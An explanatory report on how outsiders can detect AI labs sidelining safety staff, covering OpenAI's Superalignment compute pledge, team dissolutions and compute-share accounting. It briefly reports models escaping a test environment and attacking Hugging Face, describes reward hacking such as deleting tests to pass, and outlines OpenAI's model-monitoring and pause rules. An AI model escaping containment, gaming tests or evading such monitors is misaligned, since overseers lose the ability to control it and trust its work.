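# How outsiders can tell when an AI lab is sidelining its safety staff

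## What does it mean to sideline a safety team without firing anyone?

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable AI models. These labs employ people to find, measure, reduce or report the dangers of the models. Their teams go by many names (safety, alignment, preparedness, responsible AI), and the names change often, so we call all of these people the lab's safety function.

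Sidelining a safety team means reducing its resources, access or authority while its staff stay employed. Managers can do this by giving the team's computing time to someone else, leaving posts empty, or putting the team under an executive who has a launch date to meet.

### What safety staff do

OpenAI's job advertisements and policy documents describe in some detail what the company asks of its safety staff. Because OpenAI wrote them, they are much weaker evidence of how much anyone listens to those staff.

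Some of the staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a company's network. Somebody has to decide what to test for. OpenAI's job advertisement *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* sought a person to map out how the company's models might cause severe harm, through misuse or loss of human control, and to check that the tests cover those routes. Other staff do alignment research, which studies how to make a model pursue the aims its developers intended and how to notice when it does not. Others write safeguards, such as filters that block requests for weapon designs. OpenAI's advertisement *Data Scientist, Preparedness* stressed that the job went beyond running tests and included building mitigations and systems that catch problems early.

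Monitoring has become a larger part of safety staff's job as labs let models act on their own for long stretches. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026, after its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Automated monitors should alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which on paper gives them real power over an expensive training run.

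Safety staff usually have less power over releases than company leaders do. Many labs publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous abilities the lab tests for and what it does when it finds them. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The group reads one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Test findings can therefore lose force when the testers write their reports, when the group makes its recommendation, and when leadership decides.

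### Five things their influence depends on

A safety team's influence depends on having people, compute, access to models and plans, a say over releases, and a reporting line to someone who can act. A lab can take away any of these without firing anyone.

A lab can sideline a safety team by lending its people to other teams. Only five of the forty safety staff know how to test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Managers lend these five to the product group for three months to rescue a late launch, then renew the loan twice. The company's headcount stays the same, but for nine months nobody in the safety function can do one of its main jobs. Similar shortages are common in neighbouring fields. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible-AI work in companies, which includes fairness and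 privacy as well as safety. In many of them, staff described severe understaffing, with companies putting engineers on core model development first.

Compute is the chip time used to train, test and run AI models, and safety research takes a lot of it. In the imaginary lab, the alignment team keeps its full quota, but its jobs now run at the lowest priority and product jobs interrupt them. An experiment that should take a week takes two months, and the model ships after six weeks, before the experiment finishes. The safety compute share (the fraction of a lab's compute spent on safety work, under a stated definition) might look healthy in the lab's plans but be much lower in its usage logs. The best-known dispute of this kind is over compute that OpenAI promised to an alignment team.

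A lab can easily sideline its safety testers by withdrawing their early access to models, because it loses nothing by doing so. Suppose the testers used to receive each new model six weeks before release, but now receive it four days before and learn the launch date from the marketing calendar. They have time for only some of their usual tests, and a bad result comes too late to change much.

A lab can take away its safety lead's power to block releases by changing the wording of a form. For example, a release form that once required the safety lead's approval might now require only confirmation that she was informed. She still attends the same meeting and receives the same papers, but she can no longer stop a release.

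A team's reporting line is the chain of managers from the team up to the chief executive or the board. Suppose the head of testing used to report to the chief executive and now reports to the vice-president who ships the models. The vice-president writes her performance review and chooses which of her findings go further up. Her team used to be an independent safety team, whose reporting line reaches the top without passing through the managers whose work it checks. It is now an embedded safety team, which reports to the managers who build or ship the models. Embedding has serious defenders, who think that safety staff catch more problems when they are close to the engineers, so this move is weaker evidence of sidelining than the rewritten release form.

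The five also depend on one another. A team with plenty of compute but no say over releases can publish good papers about models that the lab releases whatever the papers find. If a team can veto a release but doesn't get early access to the model, it has to decide whether to block the release without having studied the model first.

### What counts as sidelining

Sidelining differs from open dismissal, in which staff lose their jobs, and from voluntary departure. People leave labs for money, because of illness, to found companies, or because they have lost an argument, and outsiders can't tell which from the resignation alone. A departure becomes sidelining if the lab then leaves the post empty or gives the successor less authority. An ordinary reorganisation changes titles, team names and managers without reducing the safety staff's resources, access, authority or independence. For example,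 a lab could split its safety function into a biology group and a cyber group without sidelining anyone, provided each group kept its old staff, chips, early access to models and voice in the release meeting, and both reported to the same independent head.

In practice, a safety team counts as sidelined when it loses capacity or authority, whatever the motive. A vice-president who moves chips from testing to a product may want to silence the testers, may believe the testing is already good enough, or may not have thought about it at all. The model goes untested in each case, and outsiders almost never see the documents that would reveal the motive.

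By this test, a lab that runs short of chips and cuts every team's allocation by a third has sidelined its safety function too, though few people would call that a scandal. The word "sidelined" describes a loss, whether or not the loss was defensible. A borderline case is a team that keeps its forty people while the number of models it must test triples. Nobody has taken anything away, but each model gets a third of the attention, so headcount means little without some measure of the workload.

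### Structures kept for show

A company may benefit from keeping a team it does not use. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their departments and programmes because society expects them to. Having the expected department makes an organisation look proper and modern, which brings it resources and protects it from charges of negligence, whether or not the department improves the work. One of their examples was safety programmes, which organisations add as laws and public opinion come to demand them.

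But the expected structure often gets in the way of daily work. Dropping it would damage an organisation's reputation, and following it fully would make the organisation less efficient. Meyer and Rowan thought that many organisations therefore keep the structure but let the work go on without it. They called this decoupling. Managers inspect little, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, in their example, "treat, not cure, patients". Everyone inside and outside assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly, and Meyer and Rowan insisted that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent". People in a decoupled organisation can be sincere, which is another reason to leave motive out of the test.

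They expected decoupling mostly where outsiders have trouble judging the product. A buyer or a government can inspect a car, but much of what a safety team produces is harm that did not happen, which is about as hard to inspect as anything a company makes.

Sidelining means that a safety team loses influence it once had, whereas a decoupled team may have had none from the day the lab announced it. An outsider who watches only for changes will miss a team that never had any influence.

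*Institutionalized Organizations* is theoretical and doesn't test any of this. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) looked for decoupling inside technology companies. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. Four of the interviewees worked in machine learning without an ethics role, which gave the study a perspective from outside ethics work.

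Product teams were friendly and said they wanted to help, and hardly anyone reported open hostility. But the ethics staff lacked the authority to require changes before a launch, and they lacked money and staff time of their own. Product teams often consulted them late, when a model was already trained and the launch date was close. One director outside the ethics teams said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because "launches are reviewed" and problems rarely came up. However, academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

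The staff had so little formal power that they relied on persuasion and personal contacts to get results, and reorganisations disrupted this. One intern had three bosses in three months. Even a reorganisation that leaves a weak team's quota, title and reporting line unchanged can cut the friendships it relied on to get anything done, and this loss would not appear on an organisation chart.

The study cannot show how common any of this is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the worst-treated may have refused. The interviewees worked mainly on fairness and related harms at unnamed companies, not specifically on catastrophic risks at frontier labs.

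Larger counts point the same way, though they too have weaknesses. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often put responsible-AI work behind other AI development. This counts papers rather than companies, and the reviewers also saw some improvement in 2024 and 2025, as more firms created dedicated posts. An older survey measured decoupling more directly. *How Serious Is Big Business About Ethics*, a University of Delaware press release on work by Gary Weaver, Linda Treviño and Philip Cochran, reports that 98% of 254 large American companies had an ethics code or policy. In 137 of them a single officer was responsible for ethics, and more than half of these companies said the officer spent a tenth or less of their working time on it. Only 19 had an officer who spent more than nine-tenths. The share of working time is a better guide than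 a mission statement to whether such a post is more than a title.

Outside pressure may not stop a lab from sidelining its safety team. *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance* (1999), which used survey and archival data on corporate ethics programmes, generally supported the theory that external pressure encourages programmes that are easy to decouple from a company's regular activities, while commitment from top managers can produce either these or integrated programmes. Public demands for a safety team could therefore lead a lab to create one that has little influence on its decisions.

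An empty programme can also do damage. MacLean and Behnam (2010), in *The Dangers of Decoupling*, studied a large financial services firm where deceptive selling was widespread. They concluded that its compliance programme, which was separate from the core business, made the firm look legitimate and so helped the misconduct become routine. MacLean, Litzky and Holderness (2015), in *When Organizations Don’t Walk Their Talk*, surveyed 182 professionals in pharmaceuticals and finance and found that decoupled ethics programmes were associated with cynicism and unethical behaviour. It is hard to tell from such a survey whether the empty programmes caused the bad behaviour or bad management caused both.

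### Why a dismissal is easier to see

Sidelining a safety team can take a year of small decisions, each with an ordinary explanation, and the company has no reason to announce any of them. The people who know most about it still work there and have careers and confidentiality agreements to think of. A dismissal is easier for outsiders to identify because it happens on a specific date and reporters can ask the company to confirm or deny it. The person dismissed may also have a severance agreement to negotiate and a grievance to air.

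Even when the news gets out, the two sides may disagree about what happened. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI then told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. As TNW pointed out, nobody disputed that senior staff in existing teams each held part of the work. The disagreement was over whether to call that disbanding the team. To decide whether it was sidelining, an outsider would need to know whether those leaders kept the old team's compute, its early access to models and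 its standing in release decisions. Neither the Financial Times report nor OpenAI's reply settled that.

Smaller moves are even more ambiguous. Platformer's exclusive *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* gave only "recent weeks" as the date the seven-person team ended. All seven moved to other teams, and their leader received the title of chief futurist. A lab might do this to a team it wanted to sideline or to one that had finished its project. An outsider needs to estimate the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a sign is if a team is being sidelined than if it is not. If titles changed in six of ten sidelined teams and five of ten healthy ones, the ratio would be 1.2, and seeing a title change should hardly change anybody's mind.

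## What happened to the compute OpenAI promised its alignment team, and could outsiders have checked?

A promise of compute should be easier to check than the meaning of a new job title, because a lab can count its chips. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team's job was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, which OpenAI said it did not know how to do. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher.

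Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team. People who knew its work told reporters that the team had never received close to 20%, while OpenAI told US senators that it was keeping its promise. Both statements could be true, because OpenAI had left open several ways of counting the 20%.

### How the team ran short of compute

Kahn (2024) gave the first detailed account in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, which Fortune published four days after Leike resigned. OpenAI gave each team a compute budget, which it reviewed every quarter. Researchers who started a project between reviews could request extra chip time, called "flex" compute. Six people familiar with the alignment team's work told Kahn that its budget never came near 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that senior managers routinely rejected its flex requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice-president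 of research, relayed the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

The team did get some work done. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But one source said the compute shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The six sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company, or both.

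Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, days after Sutskever left, and wrote on X under his own name that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that its research was getting harder to do. He led the team, so this is first-hand evidence that it wanted more compute than it got, though he gave no figures. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work in the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied on X that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and they stressed rigorous testing and learning from experience. They did not address the complaint about compute in the passages Kahn quoted.

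Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. One said the team had been short from the start. Five others said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman, with Sutskever's vote, and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever never returned to work. According to the sources, he had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to win an argument over chips.

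If the five are right, the team lost access to compute, which is sidelining. The other account is closer to decoupling, because the team would never have had the compute. OpenAI benefited from announcing the team, and Leike later called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool".

He said this to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, whose investigation of Altman appeared in the New Yorker in April 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes their passage on the team in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it actually received 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike raised this with Murati, who, according to the New Yorker, told him to stop pressing because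 the commitment had never been realistic.

The New Yorker's four sources may include some of Kahn's six, so the two reports can't be counted as ten independent witnesses. All of them were close enough to the team to have a good idea of how much compute it received. But to calculate a percentage, they also needed to know the whole company's compute, which people on a research team could easily get wrong. Their claim that the team got far less than 20% is therefore better supported than the specific figure of 1% to 2%.

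Murati's reported answer would be stronger evidence than the percentage. If a senior executive who helped decide on the team's requests thought the promise was unrealistic, the company was not trying to keep it, at least for this team. But the exchange was private, and the public knows of it only through the New Yorker.

Murati has since testified about other events at OpenAI, in a sworn video deposition for Musk v. Altman. In that lawsuit, Elon Musk, an early backer who now runs a competitor, accused OpenAI of betraying its non-profit founding. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports her saying that Altman once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. This testimony has no direct bearing on the team's chips, but it shows that a court can get answers from an executive who did not answer a reporter. Murati could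 presumably say who refused the compute requests and why.

### What OpenAI had promised

In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It wrote that the commitment had always applied to safety efforts across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that OpenAI was still upholding it.

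The July 2023 announcement gives this account some support. OpenAI said in the opening lines that it was starting a new team and dedicating the compute "to this effort", which many readers took to mean the team. Further down, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many other teams to contribute. This wording left OpenAI room to spend some of the compute outside the team.

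OpenAI had been more specific about the compute's purpose. In 2023 the compute was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". By 2024 it was for AI safety, a much wider category that could include filters on today's chatbots and tests of whether a current model helps with weapons. A company could devote a great deal of compute to those and none to controlling a system smarter than its makers.

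People also misread the amount OpenAI promised, which was a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023. Tech Brew, summarizing the New Yorker's investigation, wrote that OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power, and Fortune's headline was similar. A fast-growing company can keep the actual promise with an ever smaller share of its compute.

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never explained to the team how it would spread the 20% over the four years. The team might get a fifth of the originally secured compute every year, or only a twentieth. Suppose a lab has secured 100 units of compute, uses that amount in the first year, and then triples its use every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units. The table shows the team's share of everything the lab uses each year under both readings and under the headline version.

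| Year | Lab's total use | 5% of the original 100 each year | 20% of the original 100 each year | 20% of everything the lab uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 300 | 5 (1.7%) | 20 (6.7%) | 60 (20%) |
| 3 | 900 | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (2.2%) | 180 (20%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 540 (20%) |
| Total | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 80 (2%) | 800 (20%) |

The team could expect 20 units or 800, depending on how the promise is read. Even the original 100 is uncertain, because "secured" might cover only the chips a lab already has, or it might include those ordered for later years.

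Tripling every year is a hypothetical rate, but a plausible one. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's accounts, that the company spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion it had spent a year earlier. Spending is only a rough guide to chip time, and Anthropic was growing unusually fast.

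Whether the reported 1% to 2% broke the promise depends on how much compute the lab was using and when the team was due to get its share. In the imaginary lab's first year, 1% to 2% would be one or two units, well short of the five that an even spread would give. If the lab's use had already grown to 300 units, it would be three to six, which might be enough. Kahn's source mentioned another possibility, that the team might get 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. OpenAI's four years run until July 2027, so on that schedule the team was on track when OpenAI disbanded it.

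The company-wide reading makes the promise very easy to keep. All 20 units come to 0.7% of what the imaginary lab uses in its fourth year, so a lab that does any serious testing or monitoring will keep the promise. Under this reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while turning down every request from the Superalignment team.

OpenAI could reasonably defend saving most of the compute for later. A team of 25 might struggle to make good use of a fifth of a large company's chips in its first year, and researchers may learn more about superintelligence from experiments on later models. But a model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, supports using more of the compute early. In it, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later date, so earlier research protects against more of the danger.

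The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if a lab goes at full speed with 5% of its compute in safety research. Raising safety's share to 14.8% throughout, by cutting service to customers, lowers the chance to 58%. If the lab instead puts more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and less later, with the same total loss of service, the chance falls to 51%. These percentages depend on assumed risks, so they are useful only for comparing schedules. The model's main version also assumes that what researchers learn from weak models is just as useful for strong ones, which a lab that wanted to delay safety research would probably dispute.

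### Where the count of safety work stops

A lab's safety compute share also depends on which work it counts as safety, so it could truthfully publish very different figures. For example, a lab might use 1,000 units of compute in a year, with 15 going to alignment research, 45 to testing models for dangerous abilities, 90 to monitoring models as they work, and 100 to training them to behave safely. Its safety share is 1.5% if it counts only alignment research, 6% if it adds testing, 15% if it also adds monitoring, and 25% if it includes the safety training too.

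Each way of counting has some merit. Someone worried about future superintelligence has good reason to count only alignment research, because the rest mostly deals with existing models. But the lab's monitors might catch a model breaking into another company's network, and it would be odd not to count that as safety. Safety training is harder to classify. It prevents real harm, but the lab would do much of it anyway, because customers won't buy a model that insults them or deletes their files.

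Monitoring alone can greatly change the share. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the new monitoring rules in August, estimates that monitoring takes compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than training it. OpenAI's monitors check the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, that it produces, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that are more thorough and use more compute. The company added that the compute needed for monitoring varies widely between kinds of work.

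The 20% is a share of the monitored work only. OpenAI required monitoring when a model at least as capable as one called Sol used tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For the more capable Astra, it also required monitoring for all other inference with tools. If the monitored work uses 450 of the imaginary lab's 1,000 units, monitoring uses 90 units, or 9% of the lab's compute. If the monitored work uses only 100 units, monitoring uses 20, or 2%.

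eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) correctly describes the 20% overhead as relative to the monitored workloads, but its next sentence is about dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to policing other models. Even if a cluster ran only monitored work, monitoring would take a sixth of its compute, because 20 units of monitoring would be added to 100 units of work. It would be a worse mistake to connect this 20% with the 20% OpenAI promised in 2023, which was for research into an unsolved problem rather than for monitoring current models.

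Anthropic has published a figure for safety as a whole. In September, it estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels for that one week. A week just before a launch, when testers are busy, might give a different result from a week just after one.

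Anthropic's 6% isn't directly comparable to the 1% to 2% reported for Superalignment. Anthropic's figure covers safety work across the company, as a share of compute that excludes what it uses to serve customers. The New Yorker's figure covers one team, as a share of all OpenAI's compute. If research used half of Anthropic's compute, its 6% would be 3% of the total.

### What Anthropic's accounts reveal

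When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had to describe its compute to investors. Its registration statement, which Gan quotes, calls this compute "a single, fungible pool" that the company moves among research, model development, customers and its own internal use. Anthropic plans and assesses the pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". This makes business sense because one department can use chips that another leaves idle. But it also lets managers reduce the safety team's allocation without cancelling a contract or switching off a machine, and the reduction would not appear in the accounts.

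Gan calculates from the financial statements that compute for paying customers made up at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62% in 2025 and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, included compute for research, internal use and free users.

The registration statement also says that demand for Anthropic's compute has historically exceeded supply, and that the company is "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that Anthropic keeps chips for research instead of meeting all of its customers' demand. If so, the shortage is partly a choice. Similarly, a lab that says it has no chips to spare for its safety staff may be choosing to use most of them to develop its next model.

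Gan mainly asks which use of compute a lab should cut if it has to do more safety research. Gan's model divides compute among serving customers, safety research and capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Taking compute from customers immediately reduces their service. Taking it from capability research delays better AI systems and the point when that research is finished and its chips can serve customers. But it also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of ability arrives.

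Under Gan's main assumptions, a small safety programme should take its compute from customers if they could use the chips that capability research eventually frees. But if capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, the programme should draw on that research instead, no matter how many of the freed chips customers could use. Research speeds up less than proportionally with compute, so taking one percentage point from a very large share delays it very little.

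Anthropic's 73% is above that line, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability research. That conclusion is less certain than the accounts it is based on. The 73% measures dollars rather than chip time, and it includes free users, internal use and some safety work. Gan concedes that capability research's true share could be below 64%. Small changes to the model, such as a different guess about how fast research slows when it loses chips, can also reverse the conclusion.

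Anthropic also says in the filing that it has delayed releases and limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep up. Such delays can cost a company a lot of money, and none of that cost appears in a safety compute share, so a lab with a low share might still be making real sacrifices for safety.

### Proposals for a minimum share

Several people have proposed that labs spend a fixed minimum on safety. In a 2024 article in Science, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed minimum compute shares for customers and for "transparent safety research", and a monthly ceiling on risk. Gan describes both proposals.

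A minimum share is attractive because a lab can't satisfy it with a mission statement or a renamed team. Leike could also have cited it in the argument with Murati. But whether a lab met the minimum would depend almost entirely on the definitions. The imaginary lab's widest count, 250 units, is a quarter of its 1,000 units and falls short of a third. If only 600 of those units count as research and development, and all the safety work is among them, the share becomes 42% and the lab passes without reallocating any compute.

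Safety research also overlaps with capability research. The alignment work listed in OpenAI's August 2026 post includes better methods for stopping models from earning rewards in training without doing what the task intended. Such cheating is a safety problem because a model that cheats in training may deceive its users later, and a commercial problem because customers don't want a coding assistant that makes tests pass by deleting them. The Superalignment team experimented with methods that let a weak supervisor get good behaviour from a stronger model. Such methods might one day keep a superintelligence under control, and before then they could help a lab improve its products.

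A lab that had to meet a minimum would be tempted to call such projects safety research, and it would often have a fair case. Some overlap is harmless, but if a lab fills its whole quota with projects it would have run anyway, the minimum changes only how those projects are labeled.

Gan tries to estimate the value of knowing about this overlap. In one version of the model, a unit of safety compute also advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does. A regulator who fixes the shares in advance, without knowing whether this happens, can end up with a risk of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than a regulator who knew about the overlap would accept. Knowing only whether safety research is unproductive does not reduce that extra risk.

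Surprisingly, the informed regulator demands more safety work when that work also speeds up capability, because customers give up less for it. The size of the effect depends on the model's assumptions, but the result suggests that an auditor should find out what the safety projects do as well as how many chips they use.

Governments have not gone as far as these proposals. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to have internal teams check the controls and independent auditors assess them, and to put a board committee in charge of oversight. The accord does not set any amount of compute for safety research, according to Gan, so a company could comply while cutting its alignment team's compute.

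### What an auditor would need to see

No outsider could have checked OpenAI's pledge while the Superalignment team existed. Outsiders would have needed to know at least how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much went to the work it had promised, and OpenAI included neither figure in its announcement.

Outsiders could not have checked the promise by monitoring chips either. Gan cites research suggesting that monitoring chips could verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. But experiments to make a model more honest can use the same chips in the same way as experiments to make it better at chemistry. To tell them apart, someone has to look at records inside the lab.

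An auditor would start with OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets for every team from July 2023 to May 2024, and the contracts that show how much compute the company had secured when it made its promise to Superalignment. The auditor would then compare the budgets with the usage logs. If a team used only half its quota, the lab could fairly say the team did not need more, unless the team's jobs spent the rest of the time waiting to run.

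Outsiders would next read the requests that managers refused. These bear most directly on Kahn's report, but only when compared with other teams' requests. If managers rejected 16 of a safety team's 20 requests and 80 of 100 from everyone else, the lab was short of chips and treated its teams alike. If they rejected only 30 of the other teams' 100, the safety team has a real grievance.

Refusals might fall only because the team is making fewer requests. People stop asking when they expect to hear no, and a team leader may ask less often after being told to drop the subject. The auditor would therefore want the emails and messages about compute as well as the official forms.

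Even with a generous quota, a team can get little compute if its jobs have low priority in the queue, like the alignment team in the earlier example, whose jobs kept giving way to product work. The auditor would need to see when researchers submitted each job, when it started and how often other jobs interrupted it. Such records could also support a lab's own claims. After pausing much of its research in the summer of 2026, OpenAI said that it was moving safety and alignment work into its new, more secure systems first. Records of when each job moved would show whether safety and alignment work did go first.

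A list of chip types would help to test the claim about the oldest cluster. If an old chip runs at a third of the speed of a new one, 3,000 hours on it are worth 1,000 hours on the new one, so a lab that reports unadjusted hours would exaggerate the safety team's share. Even adjusted hours can overstate the team's usable compute, because some experiments need a large model spread over many fast, well-connected chips and can't run on an old cluster at all.

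Finally, someone has to check the labels that a researcher or a program gives each job, such as safety or capability, because a lab with a minimum to meet would lean towards labelling jobs as safety. The auditor should fix the definition before seeing the data, pick the weeks to examine without telling the lab in advance, and draw a random sample of jobs. Two people could then label the sample separately, using the code and the research plans. The measured safety share is meaningful if they agree on most jobs, but if they disagree on a third of them, the auditor should publish a range.

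Anthropic may let outsiders do some of this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the September 2026 post with the 6% estimate, announces a plan to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company. They would have access comparable to its internal risk-assessment teams' and would monitor figures such as compute allocation. Until they report, the 6% figure is Anthropic's estimate of its own work.

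Giving outsiders access does not guarantee that the public learns much. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a different question at Anthropic, which was how far AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

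Compute records would raise the same objection, since a rival could learn from them which projects a lab thinks are promising. The share of compute that goes to safety reveals much less. An auditor could keep the job records secret and still publish that share, how it was defined, and how often managers refused the safety team's requests compared with other teams' requests.

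## How did OpenAI's safety teams and reporting lines change from 2024 to 2026?

OpenAI keeps its compute records private, but leaked memos, LinkedIn profiles, a job advertisement and testimony in Musk v. Altman have revealed much about who reports to whom. After the Superalignment team ended in May 2024, OpenAI closed two smaller teams and went about ten months without a head of Preparedness. In 2026 it twice moved its safety staff further down the reporting line from the chief executive. These changes all came before October 2026, when the company fired three safety researchers, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

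### Preparedness loses its founder

Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, set up the Preparedness team in 2023 to test OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks before release. In July 2024 the company told employees he was moving to reasoning research, in what it called a "bigger role within the research organization". The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry* (2024) cited a person who had seen the announcement and thought the new job looked much less prominent than the old one.

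Both descriptions could be fair, since a big research job can come with no say over releases. Whether the team lost anything depends more on what his successor got. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist who covers AI, reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over as head and that Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, began running the team day to day. OpenAI did not publicly announce the move, which came days before US senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company.

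A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Kahn's sources described Sutskever's place on the Superalignment team similarly. If they are right, both teams depended on one person's standing with the company's leaders, which a successor does not get with the job. But the remark about Mądry is one anonymous person's opinion, and Candela may have built similar standing.

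### AGI Readiness ends

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied the risks of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how to reduce them. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Brundage said some of the team's work would pass to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but did not say where the other staff would go, as Fortune (2024) reported. He said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI.

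The best account of what happened to the members is the May 2026 testimony of Rosie Campbell, a former member who testified for Musk's side in Musk v. Altman. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, she said OpenAI told members it was dissolving the team and gave them the chance to find other jobs in the company. She found none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that work, which included studying how a few companies might come to control most of the world's AI.

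Campbell was testifying under oath about events she had lived through, and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge her. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, they got her to agree that building AGI probably required a lot of money, and that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. Neither concession affects her account of how the team ended. Her dates, at least as Piedmont Exedra reports them, are less reliable, because they also put the end of Superalignment in late 2024, months after it happened.

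The court never decided whether OpenAI had neglected safety. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

OpenAI lost this team's expertise without dismissing anyone. It offered people other jobs, but it did not offer Campbell one where she could keep working on the same questions. Some of the economic research continued under Chatterji. The team mostly studied the future rather than testing models, so disbanding it may have made little difference to any particular release.

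### Ten months without a head of Preparedness

Candela led Preparedness for about eight months. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI, because he wanted to get back to writing code. OpenAI told Obsolete that he had been closely involved in revising its Preparedness Framework and would probably stay involved in preparedness "in some capacity". Nothing suggests that the company pushed him out, but it did not appoint a new head with the same authority that year, so this was more than an ordinary career change.

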